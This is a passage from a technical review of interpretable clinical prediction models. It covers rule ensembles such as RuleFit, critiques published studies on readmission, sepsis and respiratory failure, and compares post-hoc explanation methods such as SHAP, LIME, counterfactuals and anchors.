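Using 20 cut-points removed up to half of the terms with a modest loss of accuracy, but five were far too few for the curved formula. Cooperation between hospitals brought a larger gain. With the curved formula and 20 hospitals of 50 patients each, the shared model had an AUC of 0.958, compared with an average of 0.771 for models that each hospital fitted alone and 0.966 for a model fitted to the pooled records.

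The lists are still long. Using data from 371 trauma patients in three hospitals, the method produced 82 rules from only four variables. Two of the five most important rules were almost identical. They had the same cutoff for injury severity, and their age cutoffs were 56.64 and 57.23.

The privacy protection is also limited. The noise gives each histogram differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 1$, which means that adding or removing one patient changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most $e^1$, or about 2.7. But each patient appears in a histogram for every variable, and the factors multiply. For ten variables, the combined limit is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which guarantees very little. The rules and weight updates have no added noise.

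### Rules drafted by a language model

In RuleFit, patient data determine both the cut-offs and the weights. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead has a large language model write the rules as a short computer program. The model receives summaries of how each variable relates to the outcome in the training data, along with medical explanations and suggested cut-offs that it generated earlier from the variables' names. A cut-off can therefore come from general medical knowledge even if the training data contain little evidence for it.

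The language model then revises the program repeatedly. In each round, it receives a sample of the training patients the program misclassified, including some the previous version had classified correctly. Performance on separate validation patients determines which version is kept. The finished program runs without the language model, so anyone can read it and trace a prediction.

Medical knowledge should help most when data are scarce. Xu and colleagues trained the method on ten patients and compared it with CORELS, which learns short rule lists from data alone. The language model's rules had F1 scores of 0.623 for depression and 0.685 for a critical care outcome, compared with 0.411 and 0.520 for CORELS. The F1 score combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct.

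These scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that labeled everyone positive would score 0.667 on this test set, where half of the patients were positive. With 1,000 training patients, the best of seven language model configurations scored 0.664 for depression. Its program correctly identified 90% of the people with depression but only 19% of those without it, for an accuracy of about 55%. The critical care results were better, with a top score of 0.731.

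Supplying medical knowledge made results more stable across random samples of patients. But results now also varied with the choice of language model, since some models wrote programs that raised many more alarms than others. The programs also return a yes or no instead of a probability, so a hospital can't check calibration or choose a risk threshold that suits its decision, as it can with RuleFit.

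### Survival times and treatment effects

Because RuleFit's last step is a regression, analysts can adapt it to other outcomes by changing the error measure. Fokkema's package handles survival times, including those of patients who were still alive when the study ended. A rule weight of 0.7 then means that the rate of death at any moment is about twice as high for patients who meet the rule. The standard model assumes that this ratio stays the same over time.

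To study treatment effects, an analyst can give each rule a second weight that applies only to treated patients:

$$F(x, T) = a_0 + \sum_k a_k r_k(x) + T\Big(b_0 + \sum_k b_k r_k(x)\Big)$$

Here $T$ is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others. The weight $a_k$ shows how the untreated outcome differs for patients who meet rule $k$, and $b_k$ shows how the treatment effect differs for them. A rule with a large $a_k$ and a $b_k$ of zero identifies high-risk patients who benefit from treatment no more than anyone else.

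If patients were not randomly assigned to treatment, the analyst must also account for why doctors treated some and not others. Even in a randomised trial, estimating the rule weights takes a lot of data. When a rule divides the patients in half, estimating the difference between the two groups' treatment effects takes about four times as many patients as estimating the average effect with the same precision.

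## How accurate rule ensembles are on patient data

Most accuracy results come from simulated records or small benchmark data sets. In the few studies that use hospital records, rule models usually rank patients slightly less accurately than boosted trees. The gap is almost zero for a long rule ensemble and larger for a list of five rules. However, several of these studies have flaws that make their comparisons hard to trust.

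### Readmission after pneumonia

The largest study, *Machine learning methods to predict 30-day hospital readmission outcome among US adults* (Huang, Talwar and colleagues, 2022), covers 372,293 adults treated for pneumonia in American hospitals in 2016. Of these, 13% returned to hospital within 30 days. Huang and colleagues fitted pre, Fokkema's version of RuleFit, to 61 variables from a random half of the patients and tested it on the other half.

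| Model | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.661 | 0.657 to 0.664 |
| Rule ensemble | 0.659 | 0.656 to 0.663 |
| Random forest | 0.651 | 0.647 to 0.655 |
| Lasso | 0.609 | 0.605 to 0.612 |
| Single tree | 0.578 | 0.575 to 0.582 |

The boosted trees' lead is statistically significant, but it amounts to 15 more correctly ranked pairs in every 10,000. None of the models ranks patients well, which limits what the near-tie can show about the methods. If billing records contain little information about who will be readmitted, a good method and a mediocre one will get similar scores. Huang and colleagues cite a review in which 11 earlier models for pneumonia readmission, mostly ordinary regressions, had AUCs from 0.59 to 0.77.

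The lasso's poor result is probably not a fair test of regression. The model has a single coefficient for the patient's destination after discharge, which suggests that the analysts entered the category codes as ordinary numbers. A linear effect of these codes is meaningless because their numbering is arbitrary, whereas a tree can still split them into groups.

Huang and colleagues print the nine most important rules. These two are typical:

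- The risk is lower if the patient had a routine discharge and has no metastatic cancer, leukaemia or solid tumour.
- The risk is higher if the patient is 64 or younger and the payer code is 1 or 2.

The first rule is sensible, but doctors would already expect it. Readers need a codebook to interpret the second. In the database's standard coding, 1 is Medicare and 2 is Medicaid. Americans under 65 mostly qualify for Medicare through disability or kidney failure, and Medicaid mainly covers people with low incomes, so insurance seems to serve as a proxy for chronic illness and poverty in this rule.

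Another rule lowers the predicted risk for patients with at most 11 recorded diagnoses and a low comorbidity score. This is plausible too, but hospitals often finalise diagnosis codes for billing after the patient has left. A model that needs these codes may produce its prediction too late to change the discharge plan.

### Readmission to intensive care with five rules

Yang, van der Meijden and colleagues (2025) present a much shorter model in *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups*. They studied 12,172 intensive care admissions at a hospital in Leiden, the Netherlands, between 2011 and 2020. About 7% of the patients returned to intensive or medium care within seven days of moving to a ward.

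Their method, truly unordered rule sets, has no weights to add up. A patient's predicted risk is the readmission rate among the training patients who meet the same rule. If several rules apply, it is the rate among everyone whom at least one of those rules covers. The whole model fits in a table:

| Rule | Readmitted | Training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Highest urea at least 12.1, and median respiratory rate on the last day at least 23.5 | 22.3% | 494 |
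| Longest clotting time (APTT) at least 43.1, and mean urea at least 16.3 | 19.9% | 548 |
| Mean white cell count on the last day at least 20.8 | 16.2% | 464 |
| At least six potassium tests on the first day, and not admitted after heart or chest surgery | 13.1% | 1,979 |
| At least two platelet counts on the first day, last urea below 9.2, and admitted after heart or chest surgery | 1.9% | 3,922 |
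| None of these | 5.9% | 3,220 |

The first rule makes clinical sense. High urea suggests poor kidney function, and a patient who is still breathing fast on the day before discharge may not be ready to leave. The fourth rule is less likely to work in other hospitals, because it counts tests instead of using their results. Yang and colleagues suggest that frequent testing reflects an unstable patient or a worried doctor. In a hospital that tests everyone's potassium every four hours, the rule would cover nearly all patients who had not had heart or chest surgery.

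On 2,435 randomly held-out patients, the five rules had an AUC of 0.705 (95% interval 0.666 to 0.746), compared with 0.727 (0.685 to 0.766) for a random forest and 0.752 (0.716 to 0.785) for boosted trees. Two longer rule models did worse than the five rules. CN2 produced 846 rules and had an AUC of 0.647, while C4.5 produced 250 rules, averaging 16 conditions each, and had an AUC of 0.561.

Part of the gap between the five rules and the boosted trees probably arises because the rules produce so few risk levels. A third of the training patients meet none of the rules, and the model gives them all a risk of 5.9%, so it cannot rank them against one another. The size of the gap is uncertain because the test set contained only about 160 readmissions. All the models ranked the same patients, so the gap could be real even though their intervals overlap. An interval for the difference in AUC would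 be the right check.

This model's calibration would be unusually easy to check by counting readmissions among the test patients in each row of the table. Yang and colleagues note that such rates are easy to verify with new data, but they evaluate the model using only the AUC and a precision-recall measure, neither of which tests calibration.

### Deaths from sepsis

In Wu, Huang and Chang (2021), in *Understanding the complexity of sepsis mortality prediction via rule discovery and analysis*, the rules come from RuleFit. The study covers 2,021 intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from MIMIC-III, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. The model predicts death in hospital from 19 variables, including the worst value of each measurement in the first 24 hours. The analysis had four steps:

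1. Use RuleFit to find rules, which produced 77.
2. Drop rules that did not clearly separate higher-risk from lower-risk patients, or that contained a superfluous condition, which left 62.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the 62 rules on a random 70% of the patients and calculate the AUC on the other 30%.
4. Repeat the third step 100 times and average the results.

The rule model's average AUC was 0.781, with a standard deviation of 0.018 across the repeats. Logistic regression on the original variables scored 0.765, the lasso 0.766 and a random forest 0.687. SAPS II, an old points-based score, had the highest AUC at 0.794, but it uses some variables that the other models lacked. The rule model's calibration curve was close to ideal.

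These figures are probably too favourable to the rules. The first two steps seem to have used all 2,021 patients, so the rules were chosen using data from the test patients, and only the weights were fitted on other patients. That could easily explain the rules' lead of 0.016 over logistic regression, and it may also have improved their calibration curve. The random forest's score is suspiciously low too. A forest doesn't normally score so far below logistic regression on the same variables, which suggests a problem with how the analysts tuned or scored it.

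Wu, Huang and Chang describe a second test, on 1,468 other patients, as external validation. The rules had an AUC of 0.788 and logistic regression 0.707. But Wu, Huang and Chang fitted new weights for the 62 rules to these patients and apparently calculated the AUC on the same ones. The result supports the choice of rules more than the finished model, and a model with 62 fitted weights could easily overfit. The patients came from a 2012 prediction contest, whose organisers took the records from MIMIC-II, an earlier version of the same Boston database. They were therefore treated in the same hospital as the first group, and some may be in both groups.

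The paper's table of patient characteristics is also puzzling. It lists 675 patients who died and 1,346 who survived, but it shows those who died as more conscious on average, with better kidney and liver results, which contradicts the rules. The column headings may be swapped, but then two-thirds of the patients would have died, far more than the 20% to 30% that the paper cites for sepsis in intensive care.

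Three of the ten rules that the paper discusses show how much interpretation a readable rule still needs:

| Rule | Share of patients | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Arterial pH at most 7.2 and age over 46 | 26% | Higher |
| Potassium above 4.1 and platelets at most 136.7 | 13% | Higher |
| Coma score above 9, bilirubin at most 20 and heart rate at most 133 | 41% | Lower |

The first rule is easy to accept because acidic blood is a sign of failing circulation, breathing or kidneys, and older patients have less capacity to recover.

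The second is odder because a potassium level of 4.1 is normal. Wu, Huang and Chang point out that platelets can release potassium and falsely raise the result, so a high reading is more likely to be real when platelets are low. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that low platelets and rising potassium are separate signs of organ failure.

For the third rule, the model's developers suggest that a high bilirubin level might benefit the heart and lower the risk of death. The rule doesn't support this. It lowers the predicted risk for patients whose bilirubin is 20 or less, which must be nearly everyone, since the averages in the two groups were 1.8 and 3.5. Removing the bilirubin condition hardly changed how clearly the rule separated patients by risk, so even the developers could read a medical meaning into a condition that had little effect.

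### Respiratory failure, with ten rules from five patients

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022) applied SIRUS, the method that keeps rules recurring across a forest, in *Early prediction of moderate-to-severe condition of inhalation-induced acute respiratory distress syndrome*. The patients had lung failure after inhaling smoke or other harmful substances. The researchers aimed to predict, six hours ahead, whether the patients' blood oxygen would be low enough to count as moderate or severe failure, using summaries of temperature, heart rate and respiratory rate over the preceding 90 hours.

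The training data in Wu, Liu and colleagues' paper contained 48 observations from only five patients. One test set had 177 observations from 15 patients in Beijing, and the other had 19 observations from three patients in the Boston database. A random forest had AUCs of 0.913 (95% interval 0.871 to 0.954) and 0.903 (0.808 to 1) on these test sets. The ten rules were produced separately with SIRUS as a readable version, so the AUCs don't directly measure how well the rules predict.

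One rule gives a probability of 86.4% if the patient's lowest respiratory rate was below 9 breaths a minute, and 26.9% otherwise. Another gives 44.7% if the mean heart rate was below 102, and 90% otherwise. The model averages ten such outputs to make its prediction. Very slow breathing is a recognised warning sign, but the lowest reading in 90 hours could also reflect sedation or a loose sensor. With five training patients, a cut-off may simply separate one of them from the other four.

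Because the printed rules average ten outputs, their predicted risks can only fall between 31% and 79%. In the Boston test set, only three of the 19 observations (16%) were followed by moderate or severe failure, so the rules would have overestimated the overall risk there even if every prediction had been 31%.

Two of the ten rules have the same printed condition, a highest temperature below 100 (presumably in Fahrenheit), but one gives 29.2% when the condition holds and the other gives 22.2%. The same condition can't have two different rates in the same data, so rounding has probably hidden a small difference between the cut-offs. A hospital that copied the rules from the paper would not reproduce the original model exactly.

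### Does readability cost accuracy?

Many researchers have assumed that making a model interpretable reduces its accuracy. *Using Computational Approaches to Improve Risk-Stratified Patient Management*, a research plan, calls accuracy and interpretability "frequently 2 conflicting goals" and proposes separate models for prediction and explanation. Rudin argues instead that on structured data with meaningful variables, simple and complicated models often perform about equally well once the analyst has prepared the data properly. A readable model can also make errors in the data easier to find, and correcting them may improve accuracy.

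Past clinical studies give some support to the view that readable models can predict as well as black boxes. A 2019 systematic review by Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues gathered 282 comparisons of logistic regression with machine learning from 71 studies. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in performance was zero. Machine learning did better in the rest, but flaws in the testing could have helped it. A logistic regression with a modest number of variables is readable, so hospitals at the time often had little to gain from a black box.

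The clearest evidence that interpretable models lose accuracy comes from shorter models. *EXPLORE* compared an algorithm of that name, which searches exhaustively for the best short decision rule, with seven other methods on five prediction tasks using data from Dutch general practices. The lasso, random forests and boosted trees consistently had the highest AUCs, followed by single decision trees and the short rules, which used at most five variables. Three other methods for learning simple rules or trees had lower AUCs. The size of the gap varied from task to task.

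The lasso was in the top group with the forests and boosted trees, and its model is a weighted sum that a person can read if it isn't too long. On these data, limiting a model to five variables seems to reduce accuracy more than requiring a readable structure does. The two readmission studies fit that pattern, since the long rule ensemble nearly matched boosted trees and the five-rule model did not. However, the studies used different patients and outcomes, so the pattern is only suggestive.

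Rudin also draws on the Rashomon effect, arguing that if a great many models are almost equally accurate, some of them are likely to be simple. *EXPLORE* found between 1,381 and 20,320 nearly optimal short rules for a task. However, they were nearly optimal only compared with other short rules, and the best of them still trailed the lasso. Having many short rules is still useful because doctors can ask for one that includes age and sex, or one that builds on a score they already know, such as CHADS₂ for stroke risk. The nearly optimal rules varied widely in how well they generalised, so each candidate needs its own test on new patients.

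Markus, Kors and colleagues (2024) summarize related work in *Trade-offs in the design of explainable prediction models for health care* and also conclude that the trade-off exists but varies between tasks. They found that the variables in a fitted model, and even the signs of its coefficients, were unstable. A variable's presence in a short rule is therefore weak evidence that it matters more than the variables left out.

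Sometimes a rule ensemble is harder to read than a linear model. Wan and colleagues' 82 rules for trauma patients had a slightly higher median AUC across random splits than a linear model of the same four variables, but that gain alone would not justify a hospital replacing four coefficients with 82 rules. One of the most important rules multiplies the odds of death by 1.21 for patients aged 23 or over with an injury severity score of at least 27. The rule is sensible, but its effect is small because dozens of overlapping rules each contribute to the prediction.

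In their simulations with five hospitals and a linear formula, the linear model had an AUC of 0.981 and the rules 0.962. With a curved formula, the linear model's AUC fell to 0.794, while the rules had 0.942. Developers can't know in advance which case their patients resemble, so the practical course is to fit a readable model and a strong black box to the same data and compare their accuracy. They can then check whether the difference would change any decisions at the risk threshold the hospital plans to use.

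### Foundation models for tables

Boosted trees are no longer always the strongest black-box models, because tabular foundation models sometimes outperform them. These models are neural networks trained in advance on many tables, so they can make predictions from a new table with little or no further training. With TabPFN, the best-known example, the analyst supplies the records of patients with known outcomes and a new patient's record, and the network predicts the new patient's outcome without changing its weights.

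*A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) describes how quickly these models have grown. A study in *Nature* found that TabPFN v2 outperformed all previous methods on data sets of up to 10,000 records. TabICL performs about as well and handles up to 500,000 records, and TabPFN 3 accepts up to a million. Every data set in the clinical studies above is within that range, and most have fewer than 15,000 patients.

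None of those studies included a foundation model in its comparisons. If TabPFN's advantage on general benchmarks carries over to hospital records, the comparisons with boosted trees underestimate how much less accurate a short list of rules is than the best models now available. This has yet to be tested on the same patients. TabPFN's gain could be small for an outcome like pneumonia readmission, where the recorded variables may contain too little information for any model to predict well.

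Hospitals need more than accuracy from a model. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues score foundation models on six criteria, including privacy, fairness and interpretability, and get different rankings for iron deficiency screening and heart failure prediction. A hospital can print a five-rule table on a poster in the ward. TabPFN normally needs the training patients' records, or something computed from them, whenever it makes a prediction, so sharing it with another hospital is more complicated.

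### Images, signals and text

Rudin's claim is about structured data, where each column means something to a doctor. "Lactate above 4" is a useful condition because lactate means the same thing in every patient. "Pixel 4,812 is brighter than 0.6" would be useless for a chest X-ray, because that pixel shows a different part of the body if the patient moves slightly. The same is true of a single point in a heart tracing or a single word in a doctor's note.

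Analysts have to turn such data into meaningful variables before they can use rules on them. For vital signs, laboratory results and drug records, Yang and colleagues calculated the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and number of measurements in three time windows. With the patients' fixed characteristics, this produced 550 variables.

Such summaries lose information. Suppose one patient's respiratory rate rises steadily from 14 to 26 during the last day and another's falls steadily from 26 to 14. The mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation are identical, although the first patient is getting worse and the second is recovering. An analyst can add a variable for the trend, but only after realising that it matters. A neural network trained on the full sequence could learn the difference without such a variable.

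Another option is to use a neural network to measure something recognisable, such as a tumour's diameter, and apply rules to the measurement. Doctors can then read the rules and check the diameter against the scan. The network is still a black box, so the system is only partly readable. Huang and colleagues suggest using language processing to extract variables from clinical text, which would create the same problem.

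### Faults that recur in the comparisons

Small test sets make many of the differences impossible to judge. With 30 deaths and 80 survivors, an AUC of 0.80 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.70 to 0.90. Wan and colleagues had about 110 test patients in each split, so a slight difference in median AUC is of little use to a hospital. Repeating the split many times averages out the luck of any one split, but it doesn't add patients. The 177 observations from Beijing include repeated observations of the same people, so they carry far less information than 177 separate patients would, and the published interval is probably too narrow if it treats them as independent.

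A random split is also a weak test of whether a model will work elsewhere. In the pneumonia study, both halves could include patients from the same hospitals, which have the same coding habits and discharge policies. Holding back whole hospitals would have been a harder test, and the database's hospital identifiers could have made it possible. With nine years of admissions, the Leiden team could also have trained on the earlier years and tested on the later ones. Rules based on the number of tests or the insurer's code are the most likely to fail at new hospitals or in later years, because they depend on how a hospital works as well as on how ill its patients are.

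Unequal tuning can favour either the interpretable model or the black box. Huang and colleagues tuned four of the rule ensemble's settings, including the learning rate and the maximum number of conditions per rule. For the boosted trees, they fixed the learning rate and tree depth and tuned only the number of rounds. A fuller search might have widened the boosted trees' tiny lead. In other studies, the developers of a complicated model may tune it carefully but compare it with a logistic regression that has no curved terms or interactions. In a fair comparison, researchers put similar effort into each method and train them all on the same patients.

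The most common omission is calibration, which 79% of the studies in Christodoulou and colleagues' review did not address. The pneumonia study shows why calibration matters. Huang and colleagues removed from the training data most of the patients who were not readmitted, so half of the remaining patients were readmitted, compared with 13% in reality. This multiplies the predicted odds by about 6.7. Without a correction, a patient with a true risk of 13% would get a prediction of about 50%, and one with a true risk of 30% would get about 74%. Subtracting 1.9 from every patient's predicted log-odds would largely correct the predictions, but the AUC would stay at 0.659.

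## Post-hoc explanations and the arguments for and against them in medicine

A hospital that uses a model too complicated to read, such as the Mannheim boosted trees, can show doctors a post-hoc explanation beside each predicted risk. The main methods for explaining one patient's prediction are SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals and anchors. Each describes only a small part of the model's behaviour, and researchers disagree about whether such partial explanations are safe to use in medical decisions.

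### SHAP

SHAP takes the difference between a patient's prediction and the model's average prediction and divides it among the variables. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a payoff among players.

Suppose a black box uses only lactate and age, and its average predicted risk is 10%. For a 76-year-old with a lactate of 5, it predicts 40%. The average prediction is 25% given only this patient's lactate, and 15% given only the age. The calculation adds the two variables in both orders:

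| Order | Lactate adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 15 points | 15 points |
| Age first | 25 points | 5 points |
| Average (SHAP value) | 20 points | 10 points |

The SHAP values add up to 30 points, the gap between 10% and 40%. With $M$ variables, the value for variable $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \text{ without } i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \text{ and } i) - v(S)\big]$$

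where $v(S)$ is the average prediction given only the patient's values for the variables in $S$. The Mannheim model's 131 first-day inputs have about $2.7 \times 10^{39}$ subsets, so software has to sample them or use shortcuts for particular types of model.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction, a missing variable must contribute zero, and a variable's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the variable adds at least as much to every subset as before. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof applies only after the analyst has chosen how to calculate $v(S)$, the value assigned to a subset $S$ of the variables, and this choice affects the contributions.

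In the earlier kidney example, the predicted severity is the sum of creatinine and urea, which have a correlation of 0.9. Take a patient with a creatinine of 2 and a urea of 1, whose predicted severity is 3. If the software fills in an unknown test with values from random patients, creatinine contributes 2 and urea contributes 1. If it uses only patients with similar known values, a creatinine of 2 implies a urea of 1.8, and the contributions become 2.45 and 0.55, which also add up to 3. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using similar patients but offer random patients as a simplification, which can require predictions for combinations of values that no patient could have.

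SHAP expresses a patient's prediction as an exact sum of contributions from each variable, but it doesn't show how the variables interact. A doctor who sees "lactate: 20 points" can't tell that lactate matters more at this patient's age, or what the risk would be at a lactate of 3. For a linear model without interactions, the simpler version of SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the patient's difference from the average for that variable. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself".

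### LIME

LIME fits a simple model to the black box's predictions near one patient. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a patient whom a model predicts to have flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction, and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. For a hospital record, the method has four steps:

1. Make several thousand altered copies of the patient's record.
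2. Run the black box on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
4. Choose a few variables with the lasso, and fit a weighted linear regression to the black box's predictions.

The regression minimises

$$\sum_z e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\big[\hat f(z) - g(z)\big]^2$$

where $\hat f$ is the black box, $g$ is the simple model, $D$ is the distance between the patient $x$ and a copy $z$, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood.

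The explanation can depend on that size. Suppose the predicted risk is 10% up to a lactate of 4 and 30% above it, and the patient's lactate is 5. Copies with lactates between 4.5 and 5.5 all get a prediction of 30%, so lactate appears to have no effect. If the copies are instead spread evenly from 3 to 7 and weighted equally, the fitted line rises by about 6 percentage points per unit of lactate. Neither result shows the jump at 4, which a single rule would show.

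LIME therefore captures the local trend but misses jumps, curves and everything further from the patient. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly nonlinear near the patient, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the line fits the perturbed copies of the patient's data and showing the result to the user, and doctors should have at least that measure.

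### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs, ideally the smallest possible, that would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone with an income of £30,000 who was refused a loan but would have received it with an income of £45,000.

A prediction can have several counterfactual explanations. In the invented intensive care model, an alarm set to go off above a 20% risk would go off for the 76-year-old, whose risk is 43%. A lactate of 4.0 instead of 5 would have given a risk of 14%, and an age of 69 would have given 18%. The patient can't become younger, so the lactate explanation seems more useful. But it describes only the model, and lowering the lactate might not make the patient any safer. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several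 counterfactuals, considering which variables can change, and altering related variables together so that the imagined case is realistic.

A counterfactual explanation shows exactly what the model predicts for one altered patient record. It does not show how the model reached that prediction or the original one, or what it would predict for other patients.

### Anchors, and how they differ from rules in an ensemble

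An anchor is a rule that nearly guarantees a black box's classification, whatever the values of the other variables. In Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, the definition for a patient $x$ who meets rule $A$ is

$$P\big(\hat f(z) = \hat f(x)\ \big|\ z \text{ meets } A\big) \ge 0.95$$

where $z$ is a randomly altered record. The algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, choosing the one that makes the classification most predictable, until it is confident of reaching 95%. Among rules that qualify, it prefers those that cover more records.

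Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model of 400 boosted trees that predicted whether loans would go bad. A credit score of 649 or less was enough to anchor the prediction "bad loan". One anchor for "good loan" required both a score between 649 and 699 and a loan between $5,400 and $10,000. They warn that anchors describe only part of a model's behaviour and may need more conditions for borderline cases.

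An anchor looks like a RuleFit rule, but it only describes the model's predictions, so deleting it would change none of them. In the invented intensive care model, every patient aged 70 or over with a lactate above 4 has a risk of at least 35%, so those two conditions form a perfect anchor for "above 20%". The anchor does not distinguish a patient with a 35% risk from one with a lactate of 10, whose risk is 77%.

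In the ensemble, deleting the same rule would cut the 76-year-old's predicted risk from 43% to 18%. Other rules aren't anchors. A patient with low blood pressure, low urine output and a lactate of 1 meets the second rule but has a predicted risk of only 13%. A doctor needs the whole ensemble to predict the risk, and can read all of it. A collection of anchors, by contrast, may have gaps where it gives no information about the black box.

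### A contribution of 448 to a prediction of 6

Borgonovo and colleagues found that SHAP failed severely on the regression with pairwise interactions in their study of Boston house values. Ordinary shuffling had also produced absurd scores for this regression, even though the model was accurate on test data.

House 63 in the data had a market value of 8.8 (in thousands of dollars), and the model predicted 6.0. SHAP gave property tax a contribution of 448 to that prediction. The average value in the data is about 22.5, so if SHAP started from there, the other 12 variables must have contributed about −465 in total. Across all the houses, the contributions of property tax ranged from slightly below zero to 448, and those of highway access from about −400 to just below 10.

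Borgonovo and colleagues then plotted the predictions used in the calculation for house 63. Several were far outside the range of real house values, and one was −1,000, or minus one million dollars. SHAP had combined values from different houses into records unlike any real house, and the regression extrapolated to them. The regression's interaction terms probably made the extrapolation much worse.

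This case shows that a model can be accurate, and its SHAP values can add up correctly, while the individual values are useless. It can't show how often SHAP fails on the models that hospitals usually explain with it, because this model was not a typical black box. Its 91 coefficients, for 13 variables and 78 pairs, would fit on a page. Borgonovo and colleagues also found that extrapolation had little effect for a neural network and a random forest fitted to the same data.

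The same failure would be harder to notice in a clinical model. Predicted risks always lie between 0% and 100%, so a wrong prediction for an impossible patient might be 70%, which looks reasonable. Plotting the predictions behind a SHAP value would not expose the error unless the analyst also checked whether the records themselves were plausible.

### Explanations that disagree or change

SHAP and ordinary permutation importance ranked the variables in the same Boston regression differently. SHAP ranked property tax and highway access first, as restricted shuffling had, so its ranking was more sensible than its values. Some difference is normal, because permutation importance measures loss of accuracy and SHAP measures changes in the prediction. But a doctor who sees two different lists can't tell whether the methods are measuring different things or one of them has failed.

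Explanations can also change when the prediction doesn't. LIME chooses its altered copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in its explanations. Running LIME several times on the same patient would show how much the explanation depends on the random sampling.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations under small measurement errors, duplicated information, model updates and gradual changes in the data. It found widespread instability in popular methods, including SHAP.

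Duplicated information can change which variable ranks as most important without changing the prediction. Suppose lactate contributes 0.75 to a patient's log-odds and age contributes 0.5. If the record lists lactate in two different units and a refitted linear model splits its contribution equally between them, each version contributes 0.375 and age ranks first.

Sengupta and colleagues summarise stability as $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average change in the explanation. Scores are comparable only when the contributions are on the same scale, because a change of 0.05 in probability gives a score of 0.95, but the same change expressed as 5 percentage points gives 0.17. Their tests used brain signals, motion sensors, electricity demand and images, so they don't show how unstable explanations are for ordinary hospital records. An explanation that always attributed predictions to age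 would be perfectly stable, and they acknowledge that stability doesn't establish faithfulness.

### Must an explanation match the model?

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models because no explanation of a black box can be completely faithful. If one were, it would be equivalent to the black box, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know when.

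An explanation can match a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model works, because it can use different variables. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a secret tool for predicting reoffending, with a linear model that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. A defendant who relied on the journalists' model might challenge the wrong part of the calculation. Rudin would call such approximations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

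Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, add that approximations tend to be least accurate near a model's decision threshold, where doctors are most likely to want an explanation.

These arguments are strongest against methods that replace the black box with a simpler model, such as LIME or a RuleFit model trained on a forest's predictions. They are weaker against counterfactuals, which are more fairly criticized as incomplete than as wrong because they report the black box's own prediction for an altered record.

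Rudin's alternative is practical when an interpretable model is nearly as accurate as a black box, as some are on hospital records. Bektaş and Gönen also want medical models to be interpretable by design, but they concede that simple scores and rules may be less accurate on complex data such as images and genetic measurements. One of their suggestions is a neural network that compares a patient with typical past cases. Doctors could inspect those cases but might not be able to tell why the network matched them to the patient.

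### Validation instead of explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, share Rudin's distrust of explanations but draw a different conclusion. They argue that current methods are unlikely to produce trust, transparency or less bias in decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorously testing models on both the developers' own data and data from elsewhere, instead of requiring explanations.

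Babic, Gerke and colleagues make a similar case in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). They mainly worry about "ersatz understanding", the false impression that a plausible account has revealed how a black box works. People tend to turn such accounts into stories that fit what they already believe, and may become overconfident. Babic and colleagues also doubt that explanations help establish who is responsible for a mistake, since an investigator would have to piece together partial accounts of several black boxes. They also warn that if regulators required explanations, developers might avoid accurate models that are hard to approximate.

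Babic and colleagues would rather have clinical trials of higher-risk devices and let users see how the output changes when they vary the inputs. A doctor who varies the inputs is producing counterfactuals by hand, so their objection to explanations is narrower than it first appears.

They also make an exception for decisions about fairness. If a model's estimates of kidney damage determine who gets scarce dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because patients are owed clear rules set in advance.

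Validation measures a model's average performance over many patients, but a doctor needs to know whether today's patient is one of the exceptions. Afroogh and colleagues, who include Ghassemi, propose that experts verify a system's outputs instead of explaining them. That works for a diagnosis that a biopsy can confirm, but a prediction of death within 48 hours can't be checked until it is too late to act on it, so experts could verify only the model's past predictions.

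Afroogh and colleagues also describe a dilemma in which a faithful explanation is too complicated to understand and a simple one is unfaithful. Their paper covers neural networks and language models and explicitly excludes interpretable models. A short points table avoids the dilemma because it is both simple and exact.

### Finding errors, contesting decisions and talking to patients

The best evidence for explanations comes from debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to distinguish online messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on held-out data. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The held-out accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test messages had the same pattern. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a similar case in which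 patients' identification numbers were strongly correlated with the outcome.

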